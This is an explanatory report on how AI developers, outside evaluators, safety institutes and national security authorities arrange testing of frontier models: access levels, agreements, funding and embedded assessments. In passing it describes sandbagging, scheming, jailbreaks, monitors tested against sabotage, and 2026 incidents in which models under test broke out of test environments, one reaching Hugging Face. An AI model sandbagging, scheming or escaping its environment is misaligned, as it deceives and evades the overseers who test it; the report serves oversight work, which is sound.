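# How AI developers, outside evaluators, safety institutes and national security authorities build evaluations and safeguards together

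## The partners and what each brings

Companies that train advanced AI models test them before release. Since 2023 they have shared this work with private testing organisations, government institutes that have their own technical staff, and the authorities responsible for defence, intelligence and nuclear security. Social scientists and the makers of robots and laboratory equipment play a smaller part. All of them want to know what a model can do, how it tends to behave, and whether the safeguards against its misuse work.

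The partners work together because each holds only part of the necessary knowledge. In 2023 most tests of the leading models took place inside the companies that had built them, and the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave as one reason for state testing that nobody outside could verify the results. Outsiders who test only public products are free of the developer's commercial interest, but Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that they often lack the access needed to judge the risk.

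### Terms

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. Brundage and colleagues count a model as frontier if its performance on a broad set of general tests is no more than a year behind the best. They define the frontier by capability rather than by the money and computing power spent on training, because capability bears more directly on risk. As the best models improve, a model can drop out of the class without changing. The *developers* are the companies that train frontier models, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI.

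An *evaluation* is a planned test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or how well its safeguards hold. *Verification* is the narrower task of confirming that a particular claim is true, such as a developer's figure for the computing power it used in training. An *audit*, as Brundage and colleagues use the term, draws on both and covers the company as well as the model.

A low score on an evaluation can mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to bring it out. *Elicitation* means getting a model to show its full ability, through better prompts, tools, extra computing or further training. The elicitation gap is the difference between the best performance anyone can get from a model and the performance a given test recorded. The UK government listed this problem among its research topics in 2023. A model can also underperform on purpose when it detects a test,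 which is called sandbagging.

A *safeguard* is a measure that stops or detects harmful use or behaviour. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, add classifiers (separate programs that screen questions and answers) and monitor accounts. For testing, they can also produce a *helpful-only model*, which OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines as a version that answers any request, even a harmful one. Testers need it because refusals hide what the model knows. *Red-teaming* is testing by people who act as adversaries. OpenAI uses the term only for attempts to break particular safeguards, and uses *expert probing* for sessions in which specialists try the model on tasks from their own field and judge how useful it is.

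How much a tester can learn also depends on access. With *black-box* access, the tester sees only the model's outputs. *Grey-box* access adds some of the internals or some options for further training. *White-box* access covers all of the model's inner workings, including its weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's answers. For GPT-5, OpenAI let several outside organisations read the model's chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes before an answer, because sandbagging may not be visible in the answer itself.

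### What each partner holds, wants and fears to lose

A *developer* owns the model's weights, versions saved during training, versions without safeguards, internal test results and records of use. Large developers also have infrastructure and skills that are scarce elsewhere. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI wanted to know whether a malicious group could retrain it into a serious danger in biology or cyber attack. Because the experiment needed those scarce resources, OpenAI ran the training itself and asked outsiders to review the method and results over several weeks. OpenAI says their recommendations changed the final procedure, and it published its reasons for those it declined.

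In return, the developer wants a check on its own blind spots, and findings that customers, insurers and governments will believe. It worries about losing its trade secrets and its control over what becomes public and when. It also worries about bearing the expense of thorough testing when its rivals do not. But the developer is poorly placed to be the sole judge of its own model. Brundage and colleagues point to the pressure on companies' safety teams to narrow their tests or approve a model early to meet a release date.

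An *outside evaluator* is an organisation that tests a developer's models or practices without being owned or governed by that developer. Outside evaluators bring their own methods. METR estimates how long a task a model can complete, measured by the time a human would need; SecureBio has built a test of practical knowledge in virology; Apollo Research looks for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that the developer did not intend. Because outside evaluators work with several developers, they can also compare different companies' precautions. They want deep access and the freedom to publish, and they risk losing either their access or their independence. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors regardless of the result, and some decline on principle.

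*Frontier AI Auditing* has several co-authors who work at METR, Apollo Research and similar organisations, so its case for outside auditing is partly a case for their own work. But its evidence that outside testing finds real faults comes from the British and American government institutes, which identified safety problems before release. The developers then addressed those problems.

Those two institutes are the best-known *safety institutes*, government bodies that test advanced AI models. They are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). An institute can talk to competing companies that competition law and trade secrecy keep from talking freely to each other, and it can carry questions between those companies and the secret parts of the state. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were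 still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*; developers often supplied versions with reduced or no safeguards. (NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the federal measurement agency to which CAISI belongs.)

The institutes want early warning for their governments. The British institute's founding paper describes its mission as minimising surprise, and says that it is not a regulator, does not certify any system as safe and is not responsible for release decisions. With these limits, an institute depends on the goodwill of the companies it examines. It risks losing that goodwill if it publishes harsh findings, and losing public trust if it withholds them.

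*National security authorities* know what hostile states and groups are attempting, which steps of a weapons programme are hard, and which facts about those steps are secret. In the United States they include the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the nuclear stockpile, and in Britain the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre. SecureBio's virology test and OpenAI's panels of biologists assess some national security risks using open knowledge, so the UK government's 2023 claim that only governments can run evaluations on national security matters is too broad. The claim is right where the question itself is secret, because nobody without clearance can set or mark an exam in warhead design. These authorities want to know what models could enable an adversary to do. They worry about leaks, because a test question typed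 into a company's system can reveal what the state considers important. In the US, experts from across government give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, which CAISI convenes.

*Social scientists* know how people behave with AI. They run trials with human participants and study diffusion, meaning how AI spreads among people, firms and countries and how fully they use its capabilities. The 2023 British paper included plans for this kind of work, drawing on usage data and incident reports from after a model's release. Developers hold most of that data, so social scientists' first priority is getting access to it. They have to protect the privacy of the people they study and their own freedom to report unwelcome results. Some official interest in diffusion is in promoting it rather than studying it. For example, a NIST (2026) presentation lists support for the diffusion and adoption of AI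 among CAISI's focus areas.

*Makers of robots and equipment* take part when a model controls a physical machine, which specialists call embodiment. A test on a computer can show that a model writes a valid command for a robot arm, but the maker knows how hard the arm can strike, how quickly it stops and what happens when a command arrives late. The maker wants reliable models for its machines, and it also wants to protect its design secrets and avoid liability for injuries. Public testing also has a longer history in its field. *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an AP news report of November 2026, contrasts AI testing with the work of the US road safety regulator, which crash-tests cars with dummies, publishes the data and sets national standards.

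### An example: does a model help a novice towards a biological weapon?

The partners need to measure *uplift*, which is how much better people do a task with AI than with the other means they have. Suppose researchers randomly split 200 people without laboratory training into two equal groups. One group may use only the internet, and the other may also use the model. Both attempt a harmless task that presents the same practical difficulties as the dangerous one. If 10 people succeed in the first group and 25 in the second (the figures are invented), the uplift is 15 percentage points. Four partners have to contribute for such a result to be meaningful.

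The developer supplies the helpful-only model. The ordinary version's refusals might hold the second group to 10 successes as well, and the trial would then record no uplift. That result would reflect the effect of the safeguard, but it wouldn't show what an attacker could obtain by getting round the refusals or stealing the weights.

The national security authority supplies the threat scenario, which describes who the attacker is, what materials they have, which steps earlier attempts failed at, and which harmless task resembles those steps. A safety institute can turn this into a version that people without clearance may use. Without the scenario, testers may choose steps that any textbook explains and report a large effect that would make no difference to a real attack. They may also miss the one step where help would be decisive.

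Social scientists run the trial with human participants. Question-and-answer tests are cheaper, but they measure only what the model can say. One example is DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI built with CAISI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that accuracy across roughly 30 models was generally about 50%, and about 67% for the best. Scale's research lead said the aim was to learn how much uplift a novice can get, but no novice takes part in this kind of test. DualChem also showed that models usually answer a question even when they recognise it as potentially dangerous, which is a useful finding about safeguards. OpenAI's biology panels for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 came closer to real use. Experts worked through their own scenarios with a helpful-only model and scored how much it would help someone like themselves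 and how much it would help a novice. The novice scores are still experts' estimates of how other people would perform.

The outside evaluator provides independent judgement. It sets the standard for success before the trial starts, grades the work without knowing which participants had the model, and decides what the result supports. If the developer did this alone, the company that wants to release the model would also decide whether a 15-point difference is small.

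An equipment maker contributes when the scenario includes an automated laboratory that accepts orders over the internet. The maker knows whether the machine would carry out a written procedure that biologists have judged sound.

### The institutes from 2023 to 2026

The British institute grew out of a government taskforce. Donelan (2023), in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, told a parliamentary committee that the Prime Minister had announced the institute on 26 October 2023. Its founding paper followed on 2 November, during the international AI summit at Bletchley Park, and set four areas for early evaluations: abilities useful to criminals and attackers, effects on society, the strength of safeguards, and loss of human control over AI systems. The Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety* records that the White House announced an American institute within NIST at about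 the same time, following an executive order on AI. In 2024 the British institute tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release and shared the results with its American counterpart, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*.

In 2025 both institutes dropped the word "safety" from their names within four months. On 14 February the British AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced a new team on criminal misuse, closer work with the defence laboratory, and an end to any focus on bias or freedom of speech. The minister responsible said the institute's work would not change, but its stated remit shrank, since the 2023 paper had listed biased outputs and discrimination among the subjects for evaluation.

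The US AI Safety Institute became CAISI on 3 June, according to the Commerce Department's *ICYMI* (2025). The department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* sets out CAISI's tasks. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It also assesses foreign AI systems. Because it must also oppose what the department considers burdensome foreign regulation of American technology, CAISI is an advocate for the industry as well as its examiner.

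In July 2026 the UK government moved responsibility for UK AISI to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the Prime Minister, according to its *Machinery of Government changes*. In the United States, an executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", so NIST's page now calls CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* notes that the order does not change existing contracts or statutes. Most documents on the subject still use the name CAISI.

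The centre's position is weaker than its list of tasks suggests. AP reported in November that it had no permanent head and received $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. Two former officials told AP anonymously that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politics will influence the findings, while others expect the centre to gain prominence and perhaps money. AP also reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research, but that seems too sweeping, since NIST's list of updates includes an item on a Chinese model released in mid-August and guidance on incidents that carries the centre's new name.

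Where outside evaluators work has also changed. In 2025 they typically tested models close to release. OpenAI described access to models "intended to be public or production-ready" as its default, with deeper access where a question required it. Brundage and colleagues argued in January 2026 that a model can do harm before release, through internal use or theft, and that testing the finished product cannot show how the company guards its systems or makes decisions. They asked for access to training processes, governance records and staff. During 2026 developers began to accept embedded assessment, in which outsiders work inside the company with access close to that of its employees.

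## Agreeing the legal basis, the evaluators and the payment

Before any test begins, the developer and its examiners have to agree on the legal basis of the work, which claims to test, who will test them, who pays, how long the work lasts and who may end it. The earlier decisions limit the later ones. For example, a law may already fix how often an audit takes place, and checking a claim about a whole company takes more people and time than checking a claim about a single safeguard.

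### Agreements that developers enter by choice

In the United States, the federal government tests unreleased models with the developers' consent. The American institute announced its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk. On 5 May 2026 CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements cover tests before release, assessments after it and related research, and allow for work in classified settings. According to NIST, CAISI had also renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan.

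Voluntary agreements can quickly give evaluators extensive access, as CAISI's access to models without safeguards shows, and the two sides can revise them without waiting for a legislature. But the same flexibility makes the terms fragile. A new administration reopened the 2024 agreements within two years, and SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) points out that CAISI has no permanent legal standing. Nobody can make a developer join a voluntary scheme, either. Meta was not among the five developers taking part, although SecureWorld wrote that every major American developer now was.

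Companies have their own reasons to volunteer. SecureWorld argues that taking part lets them help define what counts as safe, and that talk of AI threats increases demand for AI security products. These motives don't invalidate the tests, but they are a reason to judge the scheme by what developers change afterwards. CAISI's count of completed evaluations measures only activity. The centre's earlier work with Anthropic is better evidence, because it exposed ways round the model's safeguards that the company then closed.

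The White House Accord on Super Intelligence extends the voluntary approach to private evaluators. President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes a voluntary arrangement of internal controls, audits and board oversight. Business Standard's *US AI accord* sets out its four layers:

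- The company monitors its models during training and use.
- An internal team checks that these controls work.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator checks them again.
- An independent committee of the board receives both sets of reports and makes sure that the company fixes the faults.

The accord does not name a common auditor or a single testing method. The signatories will meet regularly to set standards, so the companies will help set the standards they are tested against. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as an invitation to press ahead and self-police. Still, the accord goes beyond what many companies had put in writing. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published safety policies of twelve developers, and seven received no marks for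 involving internal auditors.

In May, SecureWorld reported that Anthropic's Mythos model, which has advanced hacking abilities, had prompted the administration to consider an executive order requiring government review of models before release. The September accord contains no such requirement.

### Duties in law

In the European Union, the duty to use outside evaluators comes from the AI Act and the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", its class for the most capable models, to evaluate them and reduce the risks, but it doesn't require outsiders to do the evaluating. The Code, published in July 2025, is more specific. Signing it is optional, but as Stelling and colleagues explain, a developer can use it to demonstrate compliance with the Act.

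Under Appendix 3.5 of the code's safety and security chapter, a signatory must have qualified independent outside evaluators assess the model in addition to running its own tests. It may skip the outside evaluation only if the model is no riskier than one that has already proved acceptably safe, or if the signatory searched early for a qualified evaluator and found none. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

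Signing therefore turns a general duty to evaluate into a specific commitment to use outside evaluators. A company that refuses to sign must still satisfy the Act, but it can choose another way to comply. Meta declined to sign in July 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains that commitment. The exception for developers that search for a qualified evaluator and fail to find one could become a loophole, because developers do the searching themselves and there are few qualified evaluators.

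Illinois SB 315 provides for an annual audit, while California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their assessments, but doesn't require them to hire any. A developer that breaks its own framework risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is legally unclear.

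Two other California bills, both from 2025, deal with evaluators. In its original form, SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models. Outside checks would have stayed optional, but a certified developer would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over injury or damage. Under such a scheme, developers might choose the most lenient certifier. AB 1405 proposed requiring AI auditors to enrol with the state and giving the public a way to report their misconduct.

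A statute can bind companies that would rather not take part, and they can't leave when it becomes inconvenient. But a statute can't easily specify how thorough an audit must be. If the law only required a company to commission one, a few weeks of shallow testing could be enough to comply. Yearly audits also suit financial accounts better than AI models. Brundage and colleagues warn that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks, as the developer changes the model or the software around it. They propose a new review after each major release or serious incident, with automated monitoring in between.

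### Choosing the claims and the degree of certainty

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building each assessment around the developer's own safety claims, which the evaluator tries to verify or refute. This gives the public an answer to a definite question. But a developer can leave the most awkward subject out of its claims, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to set their own criteria and to widen the scope when something new comes up.

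Many existing claims are too vague to test. When Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria from established risk management, the median score was 18% and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Companies often used phrases such as "may consider" for decisions as serious as pausing development, and an evaluator cannot show that a company broke such a promise. The scores measure written commitments, so a company's practice may be better or worse than its framework.

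The parties therefore have to turn general assurances into claims that a test could disprove. For example, a developer might say that its monitoring catches AI agents that misbehave. A testable version would be that the monitor flags, within an hour, at least 95 of 100 sabotage attempts designed by the evaluator (the figures are invented).

They must also decide how certain the evaluation's conclusion needs to be. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for this. Each higher level requires more time and access, and leaves fewer ways for the conclusion to be wrong.

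| Level | Duration | Access | What the auditor may still miss | Feasible (estimate of January 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Outputs of several versions of the model; some company documents; interviews with key staff | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some model internals; samples of training logs; records of decisions; staff across several departments | Problems in areas outside the sample; long-running concealment; secret training runs | Early to mid-2026 |
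| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models in full; authority to examine any part of the company | Sophisticated deception; weaknesses common to the whole industry | Perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Hardware and sites as well, with unannounced inspections by several independent teams | Little, if the methods work: the aim is to detect active deception | Perhaps late 2027 |

At AAL-1, an auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor could say that it had repeated the company's tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In setting dates for the two highest levels, they assume that large investments will begin soon.

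Actual agreements don't always fit one level. In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher into OpenAI to examine its system for monitoring AI agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the pilot ran from 21 July to 11 August, and the pair could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. This was deeper access than AAL-1 calls for, but two people could examine only one system in three weeks, so their findings could be strong for that system without supporting any verdict on the company.

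### Selecting the evaluators

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. METR will carry out two assessments around OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), one of monitoring and one of alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches its developer's intentions. The research group Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will analyse OpenAI's models during training. It will publish what it learns, but its primary audience is OpenAI's researchers, so its role is closer to a consultant's than an auditor's.

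The four have different skills, and two of them, METR and Apollo, have a record of critical work. But OpenAI chose all four, and each subject needed its approval. This control is the main objection to the voluntary model, because a developer can pick examiners it expects to be lenient, and examiners who hope to be invited back have a reason to be.

More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Under these conditions, an independent evaluator controls what it writes and discloses conflicts of interest. No frontier developer owns or governs it, gives it other significant business, or makes its pay depend on its findings. A developer should also bring in several organisations with different expertise and let them disagree openly. The remaining conditions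 call for transparent methods and terms, protection against retaliation, and the same access as the company's highly privileged staff. METR, Transluce and SecureBio are among the early users of AEF-1, a standard set of terms for such work.

Several signatories work for evaluation organisations, which would benefit from these conditions. The letter also leaves the choice of evaluator with the developer, though it makes a bad choice easier to see.

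Anthropic's first choice of evaluator shows how hard the conditions are to meet. On 18 September, the day the letter appeared, Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would evaluate its models from inside the company. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, which includes red-teaming, alignment assessments and tests of safeguards. But Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Accenture also has the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. That looks very much like "other significant commercial business". Anthropic says that Accenture understands how businesses use AI. This is a good reason to involve Accenture in the testing, but it doesn't remove the conflict of interest.

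Non-profit and government evaluators face doubts about their independence too. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that critics, including former White House AI adviser David Sacks, question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR answers that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. SecureWorld reports that Collin Burns lost his post as director of CAISI after four days because White House officials objected to his ties to Anthropic. Burns had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, and had given up his Anthropic shares to take the job. People who understand frontier models have often worked for the companies that build them, so a strict ban on past ties would exclude many of the available experts. Brundage and colleagues suggest cooling-off periods for people who move between companies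 and auditors in either direction. They also want standard contract terms to make it harder for a company to shop around for a favourable auditor.

Developers reply that they had to start before the rules existed. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) notes that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Anthropic says that it remains responsible for the safety of its models, and that the evaluators make this responsibility easier to verify. The arrangement is not exclusive. Anthropic plans to add other evaluators, and Accenture may work for other developers. CNA reports that companies also fear evaluators' staff could carry secrets to rivals. This gives companies a legitimate reason to vet those staff.

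These are fair reasons to start with evaluators the developer chooses, but they don't justify letting developers choose indefinitely. An outside body could draw up the list of candidates, and the developer could keep the right to veto any of them on security grounds.

### Paying for the work

When the developer pays, the evaluator's income depends on the company it judges. OpenAI offers to pay regardless of the result, so an evaluator would not lose its fee for reporting an unfavourable one, but it may still feel pressure to please the developer to win the next contract. Brundage and colleagues therefore ask auditors at AAL-2 and above to draw their revenue from a range of sources, so that they can afford to lose a client.

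Anthropic pays Accenture directly, but The Straits Times quotes it as saying that in the long run the money for such work "should come from pooled or government sources". The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* traces this position to a policy framework that Anthropic issued in June, before anyone criticised the Accenture deal. Anthropic is also discussing a pilot with METR, in which METR would use its own funds.

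Under pooled funding, developers would pay into a common fund, and the fund would pay the evaluators. This would do little to weaken the tie between an evaluator and the company it examines unless the fund, rather than the developer, also assigned the work. Evaluators funded by donations avoid taking developers' money, but the criticism of METR shows that people will then ask about the donors.

Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for embedded evaluation. This is an expectation, not a contract, and neither company is paying the other a fee. Anthropic's part alone would average at least $200 million a year, about twenty times CAISI's annual budget, so government funding on this scale seems unlikely in the United States.

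### How long the work lasts and who may end it

Most agreements so far cover short periods. METR and Redwood had three weeks at OpenAI, though the November agreements allow more time. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Apollo's agreement provides for six people to spend four months on four claims. A short engagement suits a narrow claim about a system that isn't changing. But OpenAI was expanding its monitoring system while METR and Redwood examined it, so their assessment applied to the system as it stood on or before the day they arrived. Brundage and colleagues recommend stating the conditions under which each finding holds and treating the finding as lapsed when those conditions change.

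Evaluators who stay longer can follow decisions as the company makes them, but they also have more time to grow close to the people they are judging. The case for using several evaluators and cooling-off periods is therefore stronger for longer engagements.

A developer can decline to renew a voluntary arrangement after a harsh report. The AI Evaluator Forum's signatories want protection against retaliatory lawsuits and funding that continues when the findings are unflattering. They also want evaluators to have direct contact with the company's board, which would make it harder for managers to end an awkward examination quietly. The evaluator also needs the right to leave and to say publicly that it has left. A signatory of the EU code, however, has a legal duty to obtain an outside evaluation, so if it parts with its evaluator it must look for another.

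Voluntary commitments can also shrink before anyone signs a contract. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". Researchers told Boise State Public Radio that OpenAI's November safety programme fell far short of this (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz agrees that the programme falls short, but he praises the choice of assessors and notes that OpenAI acted voluntarily.

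### Researchers who test without a contract

Most outside assessments involve no separate agreement with the developer. The researchers use public products under the same terms as any customer. Those terms often forbid what a safety test requires, such as trying to make a model produce dangerous instructions. A researcher who does this could lose the account and, in the worst case, be sued.

In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers offer a *safe harbour*, a promise to protect research done in good faith. The legal part is a promise not to sue researchers who follow the developer's rules for disclosing flaws, and the technical part is a promise not to suspend their accounts for the testing itself. Researchers need the second promise because they can't test the model without an account. Under the proposal, independent bodies such as universities could vet applicants, which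 would help keep out criminals posing as researchers without letting the developer choose who tests its model.

In 2025 Longpre and a larger group called for standard forms for researchers to report flaws, disclosure programmes that cover more than conventional security bugs, and a shared system for passing reports to every developer whose models may have the same flaw.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published disclosure policies that promise not to take legal action over good-faith security research. This promise protects someone who finds a way into a company's servers more clearly than someone who gets a model to explain how to grow a pathogen. It also binds only the company that makes it, so prosecutors can still act. Brundage and colleagues therefore ask both lawmakers and developers to create safe harbours, limited to people who follow established good practice so that they don't shield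 those who cause harm and claim it was research.

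## Deciding how much evaluators may see

Researchers who test without a contract see only what any customer sees. A contract can give them unreleased models, versions without safeguards, training records or a desk in the company's office. Each kind of access lets them answer new questions but also creates a new risk for the developer.

### What each kind of access makes possible

An evaluator using the public interface can test what the product does for its users, such as whether someone could get it to explain how to make a nerve agent, or whether its answers are worse in Polish than in English. This access adds no risk for the developer except bad publicity, because every customer already has it. But refusals can hide what information the model could provide, and the testing happens after release, when harm may already have begun.

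An early checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training. Testing one lets evaluators find problems while the developer still has time to fix them, and comparing several can show when a behaviour appeared. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* reports that the company has supported outside tests of early checkpoints since GPT-4. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI says that assessors of its o3 model received both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates. Assessors need both because later training can strengthen or remove what they found in the early copy. By sharing early checkpoints, the developer risks a leak about an unreleased product and a finding that delays the launch.

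With a helpful-only model, evaluators can tell how much safety depends on the safeguards. If the ordinary version refuses to plan a cyberattack and the helpful-only version plans a good one, only the safeguards protect the public. The raw chain of thought can reveal sandbagging, though a model can also act on considerations it never writes down. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating developer shared its most capable internal models, their raw chains of thought, and non-public information on how it used and monitored AI. Sharing helpful-only models and raw chains of thought greatly increases the developer's risk, because a thief who steals the evaluator's login gets a model that refuses nothing, and a rival could use the reasoning text to train its own model.

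Further access lets evaluators change the model or look inside it. *Fine-tuning* means training the model a little more on chosen examples. Evaluators can use it to measure how easily an attacker could remove the safeguards, or to bring out an ability that the model has been hiding. *Activations* are the numbers a model computes internally as it works on an answer. Evaluators can search them for a pattern associated with deception, even when the written reasoning looks innocent. Intruders could use the same tools. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) warn in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that attackers who break into an evaluator's connection might steal weights, remove safety controls or insert a hidden backdoor.

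Evaluators with full access to the weights can run any experiment on the model that the developer's own researchers could. They can calculate how each small change to the input would alter the answer, and use this to find an input that defeats a safeguard instead of guessing at prompts. This shows what a thief with the weights could do. But if a copy is stolen, the developer can neither recall it nor monitor its use, because it can run on anyone's servers. Evaluators seldom need their own copy, because the developer can keep the weights on its machines and let evaluators run their experiments there.

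With access to training data and records, evaluators can check whether test questions were in the training data, which would make the scores meaningless. They can also see which behaviour the training rewarded and whether the company's own tests found problems that it did not publish. This material may be worth more to a competitor than the model itself, since it shows how to build the next one. It can also become evidence in a lawsuit. Charnock and colleagues cite the case of Capital One, a bank that a federal court ordered to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach.

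The widest access covers staff, internal messages and live systems. An evaluator needs this access to learn whether the monitoring runs as the documents describe, who reads its alerts and what happens next. Employees can also point out problems that an outsider would not think to ask about. The developer loses some control over what evaluators learn, because they may overhear an unrelated conversation or hear a complaint that an employee never took to management.

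These kinds of access can't be strictly ranked. An evaluator with the full weights still can't tell whether someone switched off a monitor on a particular day, and an evaluator who can read the monitor's records may not need the weights.

### The case against black-box audits

The best-known argument for deeper access is *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), by Stephen Casper and colleagues. Auditors with black-box access try a tiny fraction of the possible inputs and learn little about the rest. When the system fails, they can't tell which component caused the failure, so they can do little to help the developer fix it. If they ask the model to explain its answer, the explanation may be false.

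Casper and colleagues argue that access to weights, activations and fine-tuning lets auditors run stronger attacks and understand the model better. They also want auditors to have *outside-the-box* access, which covers code, documents, training data and the company's internal test results. With these, auditors can examine how the company built the system and aim their tests at its likely weak points. An audit report should state what access the auditors had, since readers can't otherwise judge how much a clean result means.

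The argument is convincing when a developer claims that something is absent, such as a hidden tendency to deceive. A thousand honest answers are weak evidence for that claim, because the tendency might appear only under conditions the testers never produced. The argument is less convincing when evaluators want to show that a fault exists. One working jailbreak, a prompt that gets round the safeguards, disproves the claim that they always hold, and anyone can find one through the public interface, although examining the weights might show why it works.

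The value of white-box access also depends on the methods for using it. Researchers can find activation patterns that accompany deception in their experiments, but not finding one in a new model doesn't prove that the model is honest. An evaluator with two weeks could therefore learn less from the weights than from the training records.

The incidents of 2026 strengthen the case for outside-the-box access in particular. Charnock, Casper and colleagues point out that models under test at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta reached other organisations' systems through weaknesses in the companies' test environments. An evaluator could have questioned those models for months, or studied their weights, without learning that a test environment was open to the internet.

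### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded assessments, which usually take place in the developer's offices, give evaluators the widest access. Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and food production. In March 2026 METR carried out the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer, a three-week pilot in which one staff member tested part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents.

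Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation GovAI, see five benefits in having evaluators work on site. The most surprising is security. A remote evaluator needs login details that work over the internet, and an attacker can steal them. An evaluator on site can use a company laptop in a locked room, so the developer can show more with less risk of a break-in.

Embedded evaluators can also examine risks that depend on the company's own systems, such as what its AI agents are allowed to do and who monitors them. A developer could build a copy of these systems for remote testing, but it would have to keep the copy up to date, and the evaluator would struggle to confirm that the copy matched the original. Third, evaluators on site can investigate in more depth, because they can attend meetings, follow up a surprising answer and notice when a document doesn't match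 what they observe.

The other two benefits are that evaluators may find a weakness before it causes harm and that, if something does go wrong, they already have contracts and permissions in place and know something about the systems. Developers have a financial interest in both. OpenAI reported great cost and delays to its research after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

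Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that most of this value comes from deeper access. A developer that brought evaluators into its office but showed them only what remote testers see would gain little beyond better security.

They also discuss three challenges, one of which is the risk to trade secrets. Working on site makes theft over the network less likely but lets evaluators learn more. Developers can limit this risk with supervision, vetting and restrictions on what leaves the building. An evaluator bound by a cooling-off period might be a smaller risk than an employee, who may be free to join a competitor at once.

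The second challenge is that evaluators may find something embarrassing or unlawful. Charnock and colleagues say developers will largely have to accept this risk, because an assessment that can't turn out badly provides no assurance. But while assessments are voluntary, only the companies that agree to them bear this risk. Charnock and colleagues mention exit clauses, which would let a developer withdraw before the findings appear. Such a clause might persuade a hesitant company to take part, but it would also let the company leave when the public most needs the findings.

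Finally, embedded work takes time. The developer has to provide engineers, lawyers and security staff, and the few qualified evaluation organisations may have to move people off pre-release testing. Standard contracts and a single contact at the developer would reduce the burden.

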